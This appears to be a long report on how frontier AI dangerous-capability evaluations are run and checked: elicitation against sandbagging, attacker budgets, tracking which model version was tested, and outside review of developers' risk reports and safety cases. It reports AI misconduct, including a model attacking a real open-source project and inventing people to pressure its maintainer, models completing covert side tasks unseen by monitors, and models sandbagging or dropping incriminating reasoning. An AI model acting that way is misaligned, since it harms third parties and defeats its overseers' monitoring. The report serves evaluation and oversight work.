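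The example had to come from the task being tested. Training on other tasks didn't work, and neither did training the model not to refuse. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that in their smaller models, examples of one type of problem often unlocked others, but Taylor and colleagues' result suggests that testers shouldn't count on this. A team that wants to test for a dangerous skill may need a correct demonstration of that skill, which could be unsafe to produce or beyond any expert it can hire.

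The recovery rate in this experiment was 100%, but only two models were tested. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a method that fails more than three-quarters of the time. Both models also came from the same base model. Taylor and colleagues caution that an ability hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than one a model conceals for reasons of its own. The experiment is a good reason to include this kind of training in an evaluation, but it isn't enough to estimate the miss rate for a new frontier model.

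A developer could produce better evidence by hiding a harmless ability in a copy of its own model and checking whether its testers can recover it, as in the proficiency test described earlier. METR suggested this type of check in 2024. The recovery rate would apply only to abilities hidden in similar ways.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the safety research group Redwood Research, sets out what a developer has to argue before relying on training to remove sandbagging. Any sandbagging on the final test must also occur during training, or training can't correct it. Training must also penalise poor performance, which requires examples or graders good enough to distinguish the model's best work from its second best. The paper adds that a score far below the trend set by earlier models would be suspicious. But many abilities develop unpredictably, so a score that fits the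 trend is only weak reassurance.

### Matching effort to the attacker

Redwood Research matches effort to the attacker in the risk model by comparing labour and skill. For instance, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. AISI's protocol similarly compares attackers by technical ability, subject knowledge and access to computing power.

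Computing power is often cheap. In AISI's cyber tests, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. The attacker in Goemans and colleagues' cyber template, a data analyst, has $1,000, enough for about 100 attempts at the average price. A developer that stops at 2 million tokens to save money is therefore using a smaller budget than this attacker could afford.

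Irregular proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes to estimate what an attacker can expect to pay for one success. As the budget per attempt grows, this figure falls at first because short attempts rarely succeed, then rises because the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget at which it is lowest is a sensible minimum for a test about ordinary criminals, but too low for one about a hostile state, which might pay ten times as much for a success.

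No matter how much evaluators spend, they can't reproduce a state's private data or a technique that researchers publish after the model's release. Redwood Research concedes that a developer probably can't assemble a team to stand in for the entire research community. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have found hidden abilities in many models, sometimes long after release.

Developers can partly address this by repeating the tests as elicitation techniques improve. Lone attackers mostly depend on published methods, and the developer's team can read the same papers. Retesting works only while the developer controls the model and can add safeguards or withdraw access if a new test reveals a danger. If the weights are public or stolen, a later test can still reveal the danger, but the developer can't take the model back.

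The developer can also leave a margin between the measured score and the threshold. Under METR's procedure, testers declare that their margin is sufficient and later check whether the model's actual performance stayed within it. Several successful predictions would be good evidence that the next margin is sufficient, although they would provide little evidence about what an attacker with secret data could achieve.

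If a model's score keeps rising with the token budget, falling token prices use up such a margin even if nobody invents anything. If the price of tokens halved every year, an attacker with a fixed amount of money could double the number of tokens per attempt each year. Model B would then reach the dangerous score in two and a half years with the same weights and software.

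## Version control

Model B's score would go out of date even if its developer changed nothing, and developers change their models often. Anthropic released the successor to Mythos 5.1 after only ten weeks. An inability argument therefore also requires that the model people use be the one the developer tested, or differ from it only in ways that cannot make it more dangerous. A low score is still good evidence if the developer adds a filter after the test, but it may be too low if the developer adds a search tool.

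Process evidence is unusually well suited to showing that the tested model is the deployed one, because a developer can show this from records alone. It can compute a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short code that would almost certainly change if even one number in the file did. If the tested file and the file on the company's servers have the same hash, the weights are the same, although the weights are only part of what people use.

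### What a record has to identify

A change in any of the following can change a score:

- the snapshot of the weights
- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's request
- the tools, such as web search or a program for running code
- the agent software
- the safeguards, and whether they were on or off
- the version of the test set
- the grading code, including the version of any AI model that does the grading

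The system card for Mythos 5.1 has examples of several of these. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt on its website improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Anthropic ran ExploitBench, a test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, with two versions of the agent software, one of which prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. Anthropic also added problems to CoBench, its test of diagnosing real engineering faults, after publishing scores in August, so the September scores aren't directly comparable with those.

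Results for two versions of a model can be hard to compare if the evaluation also uses a second model whose version has changed. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.1 could complete a hidden side task without a monitoring model noticing. With extended reasoning switched off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time when monitored by Claude Opus 4.8, while the older Mythos Preview succeeded 15% of the time when monitored by Claude Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.8 is the better monitor, the gap understates how much the tested model improved.

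A change in a model's behaviour is poor evidence of a change in its weights, because safeguards can lower scores even on harmless tasks. paddo (2026) points out in the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, although the two have identical weights and the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity. In July, users had suspected that Anthropic had made Fable 5 less capable. According to paddo, an outside tester showed within a day that the weights were unchanged and that a filter was handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

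### From a snapshot to the released model

Expert exercises can take weeks, so testers often have to start before training ends. Testing several snapshots also shows how quickly a capability is growing. Developers test "helpful-only" versions, which lack safeguards, so that refusals don't hide a capability.

The tested version then differs from the released one in two ways, with opposite effects on the score. Removing refusals should raise the score on dangerous tasks, which makes a low score more convincing. Testing an earlier snapshot may lower the score, because the released model has had more training. Some refusals can also remain. Anthropic reports that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, though it believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

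A developer can measure the second effect by giving both versions harmless tasks that need similar skills. Suppose the snapshot solves 280 of 400 such tasks (70%) and the release candidate solves 296 (74%). The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −2 to +10 percentage points. If the snapshot scored eight points below the threshold on the dangerous test, and improvements carry over point for point, this comparison can't rule out that the released model is above the threshold. With ten times as many tasks and the same percentages, the interval narrows to between 2 and 6 points, which would rule it out. The assumption that improvements carry over is weak, because training can improve some skills much more than others.

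Early snapshots are less suitable for testing refusals, which a developer can easily change late in training. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), outside evaluators tested the model's refusal policy on an early snapshot, while the published results come from the final version unless otherwise stated. The outside evaluators' findings may have helped xAI improve the model, but they are weak evidence about what the released version refuses.

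### Tracing the results for Mythos 5.1

The card for Mythos 5.1 combines results from several versions.

| Result | Version tested |
|---|---|
| RNA sequences and virus shells | Final version |
| Long virology tasks, Virology Capabilities Test, DNA screening | A mixture; several scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot |
| Expert ratings and planning exercise | Generally the earlier helpful-only snapshot |
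| Simulated influence campaigns | A helpful-only version |
| Cyberattack tests | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off |
| METR's tests of AI research ability | Unspecified snapshot, available to METR for ten business days |

Anthropic contradicts itself about the biological tests. At the start of its summary, it says it ran all the evaluations in the section on the final snapshot. Two pages later, it says several scores came from the earlier snapshot. The later passage is more detailed and gives a reason, so it is probably right. But Anthropic doesn't say which automated virology scores came from which snapshot, so a reader can't tell whether the result of one pathogen in ten describes the released weights. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and "no safeguards" in another.

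The card has no cyber results for Fable 5.1, the version most people can use. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers any request that a filter flags as risky. The filters fired consistently on all of the cyber capability tests, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 adds nothing to what Opus 4.8 can already do for an attacker. Readers therefore have to judge Fable 5.1's cyber risk from the results for Opus 4.8, which apply only while the filters work. An attacker who got past the filters would be using the same weights as Mythos 5.1, which has the strongest cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic had released.

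### Published results from the wrong version

The clearest public mismatch between the version tested and the version released involves Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025, Meta promoted the model with a high score from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. That score came from a version tuned for conversation, which Meta had labelled experimental. The released version ranked far lower when LMArena tested it.

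Anthropic has corrected smaller errors of this type. Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It also corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from maximum to high. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from Opus 4.6.

None of these corrections appears to have affected a decision about a dangerous capability. But confusing Fable with Mythos in a biology test could matter a great deal, because Fable's safeguards would lower the score and a reader would mistake the result for the model's full ability. Errors can also go uncorrected for months. Anthropic's May 2025 card had wrong numbers for a coding test, and Anthropic corrected them that September, four weeks after publishing the right ones in another document.

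### A record for one evaluation run

The following hypothetical record is for model A from the previous section, whose score levelled off at 20%, below the dangerous level of 30%.

| Item | Entry | Change that would void the result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Release candidate 3; hash matches the released file | Any further training |
| System prompt | Version 5, full text stored | New instructions that improve work on cyber tasks |
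| Tools | Command line and Python, no internet | Web search or any other new tool |
| Agent software | Version 2.1 | A version that scores higher on the practice tasks |
| Safeguards | Filters off; reviewers found no refusals in the transcripts | None |
| Computing budget | 100 attempts of up to 16 million tokens | Evidence that the score rises again above 16 million |
| Test set | Version 1.4 | Discovery of broken tasks |
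| Grading code | Version 1.4.2 | A bug that marked successful attacks as failures |
| Dates | Tests 2–9 March; release 30 March | A newly published technique that raises similar models' scores |

The safeguards entry lists no change that would void the evaluation result, because the testers had already switched every filter off. A safety case that relied on the filters would need to list weakening a filter as a change that would void it.

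The developer can argue that a change is harmless if it only takes something away from the user, such as by removing a tool or shortening the time limit. Other changes need a quick check. For example, compressing the weights to make the model cheaper to run changes the hash but usually doesn't make the model more capable, and rerunning the practice tasks could confirm this.

A model needs a new test after further training, even if the training's purpose is unrelated to the hazard, because a model trained to write better software may also become better at attacking it. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card Addendum* records that the company ran new evaluations covering CBRN, autonomy and cyberattacks when it updated Claude Opus 4 in August 2025. UK AISI also lists developments that could justify retesting: web search, longer context windows (which let the model work with more text at once),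 letting users fine-tune the model, and outside research that helps people get more from it.

The earlier results determine whether a larger computing budget needs a new test. The developer of model A can argue from its flat curve that 32 million tokens would make little difference. Model B's score was still rising, so its developer has to test again.

Generation speed can also matter. Mythos 5.2 has an optional mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times faster. This doesn't affect the result of a test that limited the number of tokens, but if the test stopped each attempt after two hours, an attacker using the faster mode could now get up to 2.5 times as far through a long task in the same time.

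### When a result should lapse

A developer can keep such a record up to date because it controls the model, but outsiders may not notice when the model changes. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, studied this problem in bias audits. Models from several providers decided whether to invest in imaginary startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and returned a year later. Providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the interface used for the audit. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

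Facchini distinguishes two ways for an audit to go out of date. In "version drift", the name still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it delivers the model, for instance through new filters or default settings. In "product drift", the provider replaces or removes the model. Neither kind of drift is visible in the response itself. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, and in the two cases Facchini could check, they gave less than promised.

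These tests measured bias, so the size of the change doesn't show how fast dangerous capabilities drift. The bias also persisted in the replacement models, although its size changed. It may likewise be reasonable to guess that a model's successor will share a dangerous capability found in the original, but much less reasonable to guess that it will lack a capability the original lacked, because successors are usually more capable.

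Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that findings expire automatically, which requires each finding to state its assumptions and the conditions under which it is valid. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated checks to detect changes in settings and in the model's responses.

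For model A, most of the conditions would come from the last column of the record. If the developer added web search, the 20% score would stop counting as evidence about the product until someone repeated the test. When a result lapses, the reader goes back to roughly the estimate they had before the test, which was 30% in the earlier example, because the lapse itself isn't evidence that the model is dangerous.

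The weakness of this proposal is that the developer may be the only one who knows that a condition has failed. Facchini recommends that every response identify the model version that produced it and that providers be required to announce changes. A version label would reveal an announced replacement, but a provider could still change a filter without changing the label. An embedded evaluator who could compare hashes and settings on the company's servers would be harder to mislead.

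### Whether testing the final version comes too late

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release is not enough, because some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A model might, for example, run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which tests of a model don't cover. Apollo Research cites the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which it says arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test.

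METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already made a similar argument, adding that, before release, thieves could steal a model and employees could misuse it. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm".

The point about timing is hard to dispute, since a test before release can't prevent harm that has already happened. But an earlier test might not have caught the problem. Apollo also has an interest in the conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator.

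Early testing has the opposite fault, because it understates the tendencies a model will develop later in training. Apollo Research reports that its work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for as reinforcement learning progresses. A test at the start of that training could miss most of this tendency. A low score on an early snapshot is therefore good evidence only about that snapshot, though a high score is also a reason for concern about every later one.

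The tested version must also match the version in use inside the company. If engineers give a snapshot access to the company's code in May, the safety argument for that access needs results from that snapshot, and the argument for a September release needs results from the September version. Testing every snapshot thoroughly would be too expensive. UK AISI suggests using general benchmarks, during training or after deployment, to detect when a model has passed the previous best, and treating that as a reason to test for specific dangers.

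## Review of results by second parties

A hash can prove that a score belongs to the released weights, but the score may still be wrong. The people who ran the test are poorly placed to notice, because they chose the tasks, wrote the grading code and usually believe the result. A second party is anyone who checks that work without having done it, such as a colleague on another team or an outside organisation. The value of a second party's approval depends on what they checked.

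### What each form of review can detect

| Form of review | An error it can catch | An error it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | The summary contradicts another published document. | Someone copied a score wrongly from the logs. |
| Checking the reasoning | The conclusion does not follow from the results. | The results are false. |
| Reading transcripts | The model failed because a tool crashed. | The model underperformed on purpose and left no sign of it in its written reasoning. |
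| Regrading a sample | The grader rejected correct answers. | A time limit cut off attempts that would have succeeded. |
| Rerunning the test | The first team used the wrong settings. | The answer key, which both runs share, is wrong. |
| Running a different test | The first test missed a capability. | The model hides the capability in both tests. |

The table lists the forms of review roughly from least to most expensive, and reviewers rely less on the developer's account in the later ones. But the more expensive forms don't include the less expensive ones. A team could rerun a test perfectly and never ask whether a low score supports the developer's conclusion. Running a different test is the most likely to reveal a missed capability, because its faults are less likely to match those of the first test. But if the two results conflict, someone still has to read transcripts to find out which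 test was wrong.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports argue that the risk from its models is low, and METR has reviewed parts of them since 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) cover sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute to a later catastrophe. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that a model could automate scientific research. In all three, the reviewers mainly checked Anthropic's reasoning and asked questions.

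| Subject and date | Non-public material | Conclusion | Effect of revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers, one staff interview | Agreed that the risk was very low | From 6 significant and 17 minor issues to 3 and 9 |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | 2 significant and 6 minor issues removed |
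| Automated research by Opus 4.6, May 2026 | Supplement on the evidence, survey questions | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate | 1 significant and 1 minor issue removed |

The reviewers called an issue "significant" if it added meaningful uncertainty to a claim without affecting the report's key conclusion, and "critical" if it was severe enough to affect that conclusion. They listed no critical issues in any of the three reviews.

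The most consequential correction came from a follow-up question in 2025. Anthropic reads its models' written reasoning partly to notice bad intentions. This works less well if training has penalised reasoning that looks bad, because the model may learn to leave it out. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When the reviewers asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Outsiders could not have found this by reading the report, because Anthropic's first answer was wrong.

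The same reviewers wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but managed only one interview before publication. They also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used to train each new model.

The reviews of Opus 4.6 show what checking the reasoning can find. The model had outgrown most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could. METR found several problems with that summary:

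- Five employees had at first answered differently. According to Anthropic's own system card, three thought it likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, which may have put pressure on them to change their minds. The reviewers saw only summaries of these exchanges.
- One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic counted that person as a "no".
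- The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked the same.
- The survey opened by telling employees that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold.

The reviewers also objected to drawing the conclusion from the survey. Even if a model can't fully automate AI research, it could speed up progress dramatically by running all the experiments while people choose the direction.

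METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests supported that conclusion, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use doesn't exist when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, so it could not make up for an equally weak argument about the next one.

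Anthropic was expected to revise the document to disclose the missing answer and describe the software improvements as "modest". These changes make the document more accurate but don't make the survey stronger evidence. The reviewers published one review of the original text and another that anticipated the changes, and METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first. This is sensible because a developer's uncorrected mistakes are evidence of how carefully it works without outside review.

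Later reviews varied more in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the August report, and called their review relatively lightweight. METR had the much wider access described earlier when it reviewed the same report's automated research section.

One discrepancy in the August report was visible only to readers of the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI's boost to Anthropic's research speed as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher than two, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public wording matched the central estimate but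 omitted how close it was to two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

### The outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published its scheming inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro along with the tests behind it, so outsiders could examine the argument with little help from the company. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the case with a team of six, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft of the review.

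DeepMind's argument has three steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
2. The test results show that the model lacks at least one of these.
3. The model therefore can't cause severe harm in this way.

The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their concerns. They then made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, looked for defeaters at every step, and weighed the test results. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case fails.

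Their most important objection is to the first step. DeepMind supports this step partly with an analogy to employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers reply with two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, an erroneous code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital caused 45 minutes of unintended orders, which led to losses of more than $460 million. In both cases, a single change got past ordinary controls without any stealth.

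Knight Capital is a weaker example than CrowdStrike because its losses fall short of $1 billion, the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they don't show how easily someone could cause such damage on purpose without being caught beforehand. But CrowdStrike alone casts doubt on the claim that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. This doubt is an undercutting defeater, and rerunning DeepMind's tests would not have revealed it. Even if every test score is accurate, a model's poor stealth is less reassuring if the model could do great damage without stealth.

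Barrett and colleagues judged that the test results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the relevant abilities in real use. They tried to quantify this support with the confirmation measures of Assurance 2.0. Doing so made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they did not find the numbers directly useful. One of their counter-cases is that testing the product is not enough for such a serious decision, and that DeepMind should also have provided evidence about its processes and organisation.

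Some of these findings are hard to interpret because the reviewers worked from public text. They could not tell whether the "AI model" included tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so they wrote their own definition. They also did not know whether the company had used the case in a release decision or written it only as research, and judged it by the stricter standard for a decision. They found no full hazard analysis, but one may have existed inside the company. Some of their defeaters are therefore gaps in the published paper and not necessarily in DeepMind's safety work.

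A reviewer who can ask questions can resolve doubts quickly. METR objected that Anthropic had not checked whether Opus 4.6 openly reasoned about cheating when it cheated on impossible tasks. Anthropic replied that the model generally did, and METR dropped the objection. Barrett and colleagues say that with similar contact they could have rejected DeepMind's case early and asked for the missing analyses before spending more time on it.

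### When review changes the score

These reviews mostly tested arguments. Two audits of ordinary benchmarks show what can happen when someone also checks the grading.

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real software problem and runs automated tests on its solution. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI reported in February 2026 that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems in training. The first fault lowers models' scores and the second raises them.

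*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested models on unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right, and the errors were in the human solutions. A second grader using the same answer key would also have marked them wrong, so someone had to work through the physics again to find the errors.

Tests for dangerous capabilities, which neither benchmark measures, also depend on answer keys and grading code. Marking a correct answer wrong matters more in these tests because it makes the model look safer than it is. Errors in the key also become a bigger share of apparent failures as models improve. A weak model that disagrees with an expert is usually wrong, but a model that outscores most experts may be right. A reviewer can settle such a disagreement in physics by checking the calculation, but nobody may lawfully try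 the procedure in weapons biology, so regrading there may only replace one expert's opinion with another's.

Review can also lower a worrying score. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed in SHADE-Arena, a test of covert behaviour. It later told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than reported. This made METR's reviewers slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

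For an inability argument, reviewers should regrade the failures first, since only correct answers marked wrong can hide a capability. Suppose a model scores 20% on a large test where 30% would be dangerous. A reviewer regrades 20 randomly chosen failures and finds no mistakes. At 95% confidence, up to 14% of the failures could be correct answers, which would raise the true score to as much as 31%. If the reviewer regrades 30 and finds no mistakes, that upper limit drops to just under 28%. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every correct answer.

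### Review as a search for defeaters

In their paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers look for reasons to reject a safety case rather than reasons to approve it. They want challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning, including outside "safety-case red-teamers", because developers have blind spots about their own systems. To decide which possible defeaters (doubts about the argument) to investigate first, the developer then considers how much each would reduce confidence, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to hold up, and how much work it would take to resolve.

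The reviewer's goal matters because "no problems found" is only as informative as the search. Suppose that 40% of safety cases contain a serious flaw, and that reviewers never report flaws that don't exist. If a reviewer who expects to approve the case notices 20% of serious flaws, a favourable review still leaves a 35% chance that the case has one. If a determined challenger notices 70%, that chance falls to 17%.

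Rewarding challengers for each flaw could produce long lists of trivial complaints. Grading issues by severity, as METR does, reduces this problem, especially if rewards depend on serious flaws that survive the developer's reply. Challengers can also be swayed by the first opinion voiced, so in the DeepMind review, Barrett and colleagues had members assess the case alone before discussing it.

The evidence that flaw-seeking works better than confirmatory reading is still mostly indirect. Barrett and colleagues recommend flaw-seeking but did not measure how many more flaws it finds. The correction about training pressure in 2025 is a good example, because reviewers who simply accepted the checklist would have missed it. But no second team read the same report in a confirmatory way, so we can't tell how much the reviewers' attitude mattered compared with their skill and access. An experiment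 could test this by planting known flaws in several safety cases, randomly assigning reviewers to confirm or refute each one, and counting the flaws they find.

Engineers sometimes deliberately use a much weaker check, the "confirmation review", in which the approver checks only that the writers followed the correct process. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) distinguish this from a full review of a document's content in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*. They wrote a program to search safety cases for suspicious approvals and tried it on a railway example. It flagged a person who had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after its submission. The same person had approved almost all the verification reports, and when the program added doubt about all of those approvals, the calculated confidence in the top claim fell by about 68%.

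That figure depends on the confidence levels entered for each part of the example, and three hours may be enough to read 29 pages carefully. The more useful finding is that one reviewer can support many branches of an argument that look separate in the diagram. The same applies when one person approves all of a developer's biology, cyber and autonomy results. If that person tends to miss a certain type of error, the three approvals add much less assurance than they seem to.

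### What a useful statement of review contains

"Externally reviewed" could describe any form of review in the table. It would also have been true of Anthropic's February 2026 section on automated research, even though the reviewers found its evidence inadequate. A reader needs at least four more facts about the review.

| Item | What it tells a reader | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material seen | Which errors the reviewers could have found | Jurkovic and colleagues used only the internal Risk Report. |
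| Time spent | How thorough the search could have been | Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months. |
| Questions not answered | What the reviewers took on trust | METR could not directly verify estimates of training compute. |
| Disagreements | Which steps the reviewers doubted, and how seriously | METR called the survey's answer options a significant issue. |

A reviewer's statement should give the time spent in hours of work, because a seven-week review may involve only a few days of reading. It should also specify whether the developer could edit or veto the statement.

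The summary of METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research shows how such details can change the meaning of a result. METR (2026) states that it relied primarily on background trends and on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one member of staff. It ran only a small number of its own tests. Anthropic's system card cites METR's findings as consistent with its own. Much of this agreement comes from two organisations interpreting the same data, though a reader might assume that they had measured the model separately. The agreement is therefore useful evidence for the soundness of Anthropic's reasoning, but much weaker evidence for the soundness of its measurements.

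## Measurement faults that good procedure cannot repair

Suppose that competent, independent evaluators tried hard to bring out a dangerous ability in the version that the developer will release, the model scored low, and outside reviewers found no mistakes in the evaluators' records. As the earlier Bayesian example showed, even certainty about the process doesn't remove all doubt about the model. The evaluation could still have missed a dangerous ability because the task was a poor measure of the harm, the testers made too few attempts, the model recognised the test, or nobody had imagined the threat. And as models improve, they start to pass the tests, so the developer no longer has a low score to cite as evidence of safety.

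### Proxy tasks that do not track the harm

A test is valid if it measures what its designers want it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 papers from leading AI conferences, calls this property construct validity and warns that without it a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. The same is true of a low score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, breaks validity into narrower questions. The two that matter most for an inability argument are whether the tasks cover the activity of concern and whether scores predict what happens outside the test.

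Flag-finding tests cover only part of a cyberattack. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 50 such challenges that the security company Irregular supplied to test a new model. The report acknowledges that the challenges run without access to outside networks and don't involve attacking hardened real targets or keeping a foothold in a system. It concludes that a strong score is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model would help a real attacker.

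According to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), researchers have mapped relatively little of how academic benchmark scores relate to practical usefulness. Some of the most recent data come from Epoch AI, a research group that gave models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the group's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. If models with similar benchmark scores can perform so differently at ordinary work, a score threshold that fits one model may be too high or too low for another.

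Most of this evidence suggests that tests overstate models' abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that benchmarks often overestimate how useful AI systems are in changing, real-world settings, and the randomised laboratory trial in biology suggested the same. Such overestimates do not weaken an inability argument, because a model that fails an easy version of a task will probably fail the hard one. However, the argument fails if a real attacker can succeed by a route that the test leaves out.

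AISI found such a route in July 2026, while running a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models and an open internet connection. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. A sealed network has no maintainers to deceive, so a flag-finding test inside one can't measure this skill, however carefully the testers run it.

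AISI's follow-up investigation found that asking a model what it would be wrong to do is another poor proxy for how it will act. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The more clarifications they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

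Process evidence can show that nobody validated a proxy, and expert review can remove some bad tasks before testing starts, but neither establishes how closely the scores track the harm. To establish that, evaluators would have to compare the scores with results in a more realistic setting, such as attacks on a defended network whose owner has agreed to them.

Even then, the small number of frontier models limits how precisely testers can estimate the miss rate. Suppose they look back at 20 models and find that five can break into the defended network, and that four of those five had scored above the line on the flag-finding test. The estimated miss rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 72%.

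### Too few attempts

Some dangerous tasks are so hard that a model fails every attempt, but that doesn't mean its success rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. With 30 failed attempts, the limit is 10%, or 9.5% without the approximation.

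Even a 10% success rate matters if an attacker can retry, because the attacker needs only one success. If the true rate is at the upper limit, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, however many attempts that is.

| Failed attempts in the test | Upper limit on the success rate | Attacker's chance of a success in 10 attempts, at that limit | The same in 100 attempts |
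|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The data analyst in the cyber template could afford about 100 attempts. To show that this attacker's worst-case chance of success is below 5%, the developer would need to see about 5,800 failures on the same task, which would cost about $58,000 at AISI's average price. The developer could afford that for one task, but much less easily for hundreds.

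Retries can make a large difference. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of a set of memory errors. With better agent software, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

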